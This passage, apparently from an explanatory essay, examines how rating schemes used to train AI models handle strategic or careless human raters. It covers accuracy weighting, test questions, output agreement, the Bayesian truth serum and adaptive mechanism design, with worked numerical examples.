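If $k$ is $1, a contractor for whom $b$ is two cents exaggerates by 0.01, which hardly matters, while a campaigner for whom $b$ is $1 exaggerates by 0.5. Making the reward for accuracy ten times as large cuts the exaggeration to a tenth but never removes it. VCG avoids this problem because it charges each rater for their actual effect on the other raters.

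Weighting raters by accuracy also relies on the assumption that their own preferences predict what customers will choose. In the college-admissions example, 80% of users slightly preferred answers without the grant information that the other 20% needed. Suppose customers always choose what they prefer, and raters report their own preferences as 0 or 1. A majority rater then has an average squared error of 0.2, and a minority rater has one of 0.8. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, roughly what Hao and Duan's formula gives for ten raters and 50 rounds, the majority rater ends up with about 800 times the minority rater's weight.

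The minority rater can keep their influence only by reporting what the majority wants. Whether they do that or report honestly and lose influence, the information about who needs the grant disappears from the data, even though nobody acted selfishly and the system worked as designed.

### Test questions and peer prediction

Some developers include test questions whose answers they already know. If one prompt in ten is a test and raters can't tell which, someone who clicks at random will soon fail. Test questions therefore work well against carelessness, provided the developer can identify the raters and dismiss the bad ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts, performance tests and test questions as infeasible for ordinary anonymous users. It proposes filtering and weighting their comparisons using a quality signal based on the performance gap between models. This may work well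 when one model is plainly better, but a user who sincerely likes the weaker model's style could look careless.

Strategic raters can pass every test question. A test question needs an answer that nearly everyone accepts, such as a sum or a date, and raters who want to steer the model have no reason to lie about those. They lie about how much they dislike warnings or refusals, where the developer has no answer to check against.

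Peer prediction replaces the known answer with other people's answers. The simplest version, output agreement, pays raters when they match a randomly chosen colleague. This can work for questions of fact, because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on, but on matters of taste it pays people to side with the majority. Suppose the ten raters only say which answer they prefer, six prefer A and four prefer B. If the others are honest, a rater who prefers B will match three of the nine colleagues by answering honestly and six by lying, so an honest answer earns the payment a third of the time and a false one two-thirds of the time.

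The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is meant to fix this. Raters give their own answer and predict how the others will answer. They earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The method relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Suppose raters who prefer B expect half the group to agree with them, while those who prefer A expect only 30% to choose B. Someone who prefers B then expects it to be more popular than the average prediction, so answering honestly looks profitable. The same reasoning leads those who prefer A to say so.

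The bonus stops working if everybody already knows how opinion is divided. If all ten raters know that the split is six to four, their predictions are correct, neither answer is surprisingly common, and the bonus is zero whatever they say. Controversial topics, on which raters have the strongest motive to exaggerate, often have well-known opinion polls. There are also equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they think.

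*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) tries to reduce what a buyer of reports must know in advance. The buyer pays people over many rounds and sets the payments using only past and current reports, instead of making the usual assumption that the distribution of people's private information is already known. The paper also observes that the buyer may not want truthful reports if the method that yields the best or cheapest ones happens to encourage dishonesty. A developer who knew how raters exaggerate could, in principle, correct for it. But a rater who scores B at 0 to sway the result submits the same ballot as one who truly finds B worthless, so the correction would have to rely on the rater's other answers.
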